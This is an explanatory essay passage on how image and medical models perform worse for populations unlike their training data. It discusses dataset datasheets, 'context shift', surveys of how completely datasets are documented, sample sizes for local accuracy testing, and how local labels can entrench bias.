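Even when models rank the same on new data, the people they serve worst may gain least from progress. Richards and colleagues tested 98 image models on Dollar Street. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy were reliably more accurate on Dollar Street too, but each extra point on ImageNet came with only about half a point on Dollar Street. Accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European homes as for African ones, so the gap between them was more than three times as large for the strongest models as for the weakest. In 2023, a high ImageNet score was therefore a good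 reason to choose a model for African homes, but that model might still have been too inaccurate to use.

### Datasheets and context shift

An easier remedy is to tell users where a dataset came from. In 2021 Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the datasheet should describe the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling, suitable and unsuitable uses, and maintenance. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the questions a datasheet should answer, such as who created the dataset and on whose behalf, and whether it identifies groups by race or gender. Högberg and colleagues would also ask dataset makers how other choices might have changed the results, and what must be true of a new setting for the labels to fit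 it.

One line in a datasheet would have been enough to warn chemists that the "poisonous" mushrooms included species of unknown edibility.

Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argues that distribution shift is only a symptom. The cause is a change in how people create, collect or select data, which Groh calls "context shift". Groh recommends three methods for dealing with it:

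- **Expert knowledge.** People who know the field list the differences most likely to matter, such as skin colour in photographs of skin disease, and researchers test the model on each.
- **Dynamic benchmarks.** Researchers specify how to make the data, including who has the authority to label it and how to record disagreement. They then keep producing new test sets and report the range of scores.
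- **Stated limits.** Developers say in which contexts they have tested a model and in which its performance is unknown.

The range of a model's scores across benchmarks can be very informative. Groh cites a network for recognising facial expressions that scored from 48.6% to 94.8% on seven benchmarks. An average would be a poor guide to how it would do in a particular office or clinic. Groh also describes a leading detector of faked videos, developed on clips of unknown actors in plain surroundings. It estimated a 2% chance that a fake video of Kim Jong-un was fake, and an 8% chance for one of Vladimir Putin. As Groh says, two failures are only an anecdote, but they show the sort of gap an expert might have predicted.

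Groh doesn't test whether the three methods make models more reliable, and each has a limit. Experts can list only the differences they think of. A dynamic benchmark of new hand X-rays, all labelled with the Ohio atlas, would repeat the atlas's error. A statement of limits helps only people who read it.

### Whether dataset makers write the documentation

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four websites.

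| Information on the page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the dataset for | 95% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the makers sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Other ways they could have sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 2% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |

The information someone would need before using a dataset in a new country was mostly missing. Some of it may be in the papers that introduced the datasets, which Rondina and colleagues left out because they wanted to study only the information found in the same place as the data.

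*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had something in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But a completed section can still omit important information. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined the content of 321 descriptions on the same site and found that only 18% documented who had produced the source data.

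Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 documentation frameworks and 22 studies of their use, and concluded that practical difficulties often prevent the hoped-for benefits. The design of dataset websites may matter more than another framework. Rondina and colleagues found that nearly every dataset on Hugging Face and UCI's site linked to work that had used it, while none on Kaggle or OpenML did, and they attribute such differences to the fields each site provides. Sites could easily try adding a compulsory field for unsuitable uses.

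Users also have to act on what they read, but Luccioni and Crawford found that many kept using old versions of ImageNet after its makers had corrected it.

### Testing on the local population

The most direct safeguard is for a hospital or platform to test a model on its own cases before relying on it. If the model is right with probability p, its measured accuracy on n randomly chosen cases has a 95% margin of error of about

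1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a model that is right 90% of the time, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 32 cases, 6 with 100 and 2 with 1,000. So the 32 labels that helped to adjust the census models would be far too few to show whether a model was safe. To check several groups of patients separately, the hospital needs a large enough sample of each.

The law requires less than this. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, data for high-risk systems must take account of the geographical setting where the systems will be used, as far as their purpose requires. The rule applies to developers and doesn't oblige every hospital to test a system on its own patients.

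Photographs are fairly cheap to collect. GeoDE's nearly 62,000 photographs cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, without counting the researchers' time. At that price, a local test with 1,000 photographs would cost about $1,080, though expert readings of medical scans would cost far more. Högberg and colleagues accept that extra ground truths make evaluation more expensive, but argue that the cost should be weighed against the harm from models that don't suit the people they are used on. This argument is convincing for a tool that helps to choose patients for surgery, but much weaker for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

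### When local labels preserve a local injustice

Training on local, accurately recorded labels can still reinforce a model's errors. Suppose a hospital retrains its software every year to predict its own patients' costs. If Black patients receive less care than equally ill white patients, the software will underestimate their needs, and fewer of them will get extra help. Their costs may then stay low, so the prediction will look correct when compared with next year's labels. More data on local costs won't fix this, because the hospital needs a different label, such as the number of chronic conditions.

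Labels based on opinion carry a similar risk. If most people in a country are hostile to a minority, local annotators may label abuse of that minority as harmless. A platform that adopts their majority vote would respect local opinion but fail the people who most need protection.

Separate standards for each group can also make the effects of hardship look normal, which is the main objection to race-specific lung equations. But a single standard has to be based on some population, and people may then be judged by how closely they resemble that population.

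The right comparison depends on the decision. A doctor in Malawi who suspects that a child has a hormone disorder wants to know whether the child's bones lag behind those of other local children, so a local atlas would be useful. A health ministry that wants to know how much malnutrition delays growth has to compare local children with well-fed ones, because their average delay measured against a local atlas would be zero.
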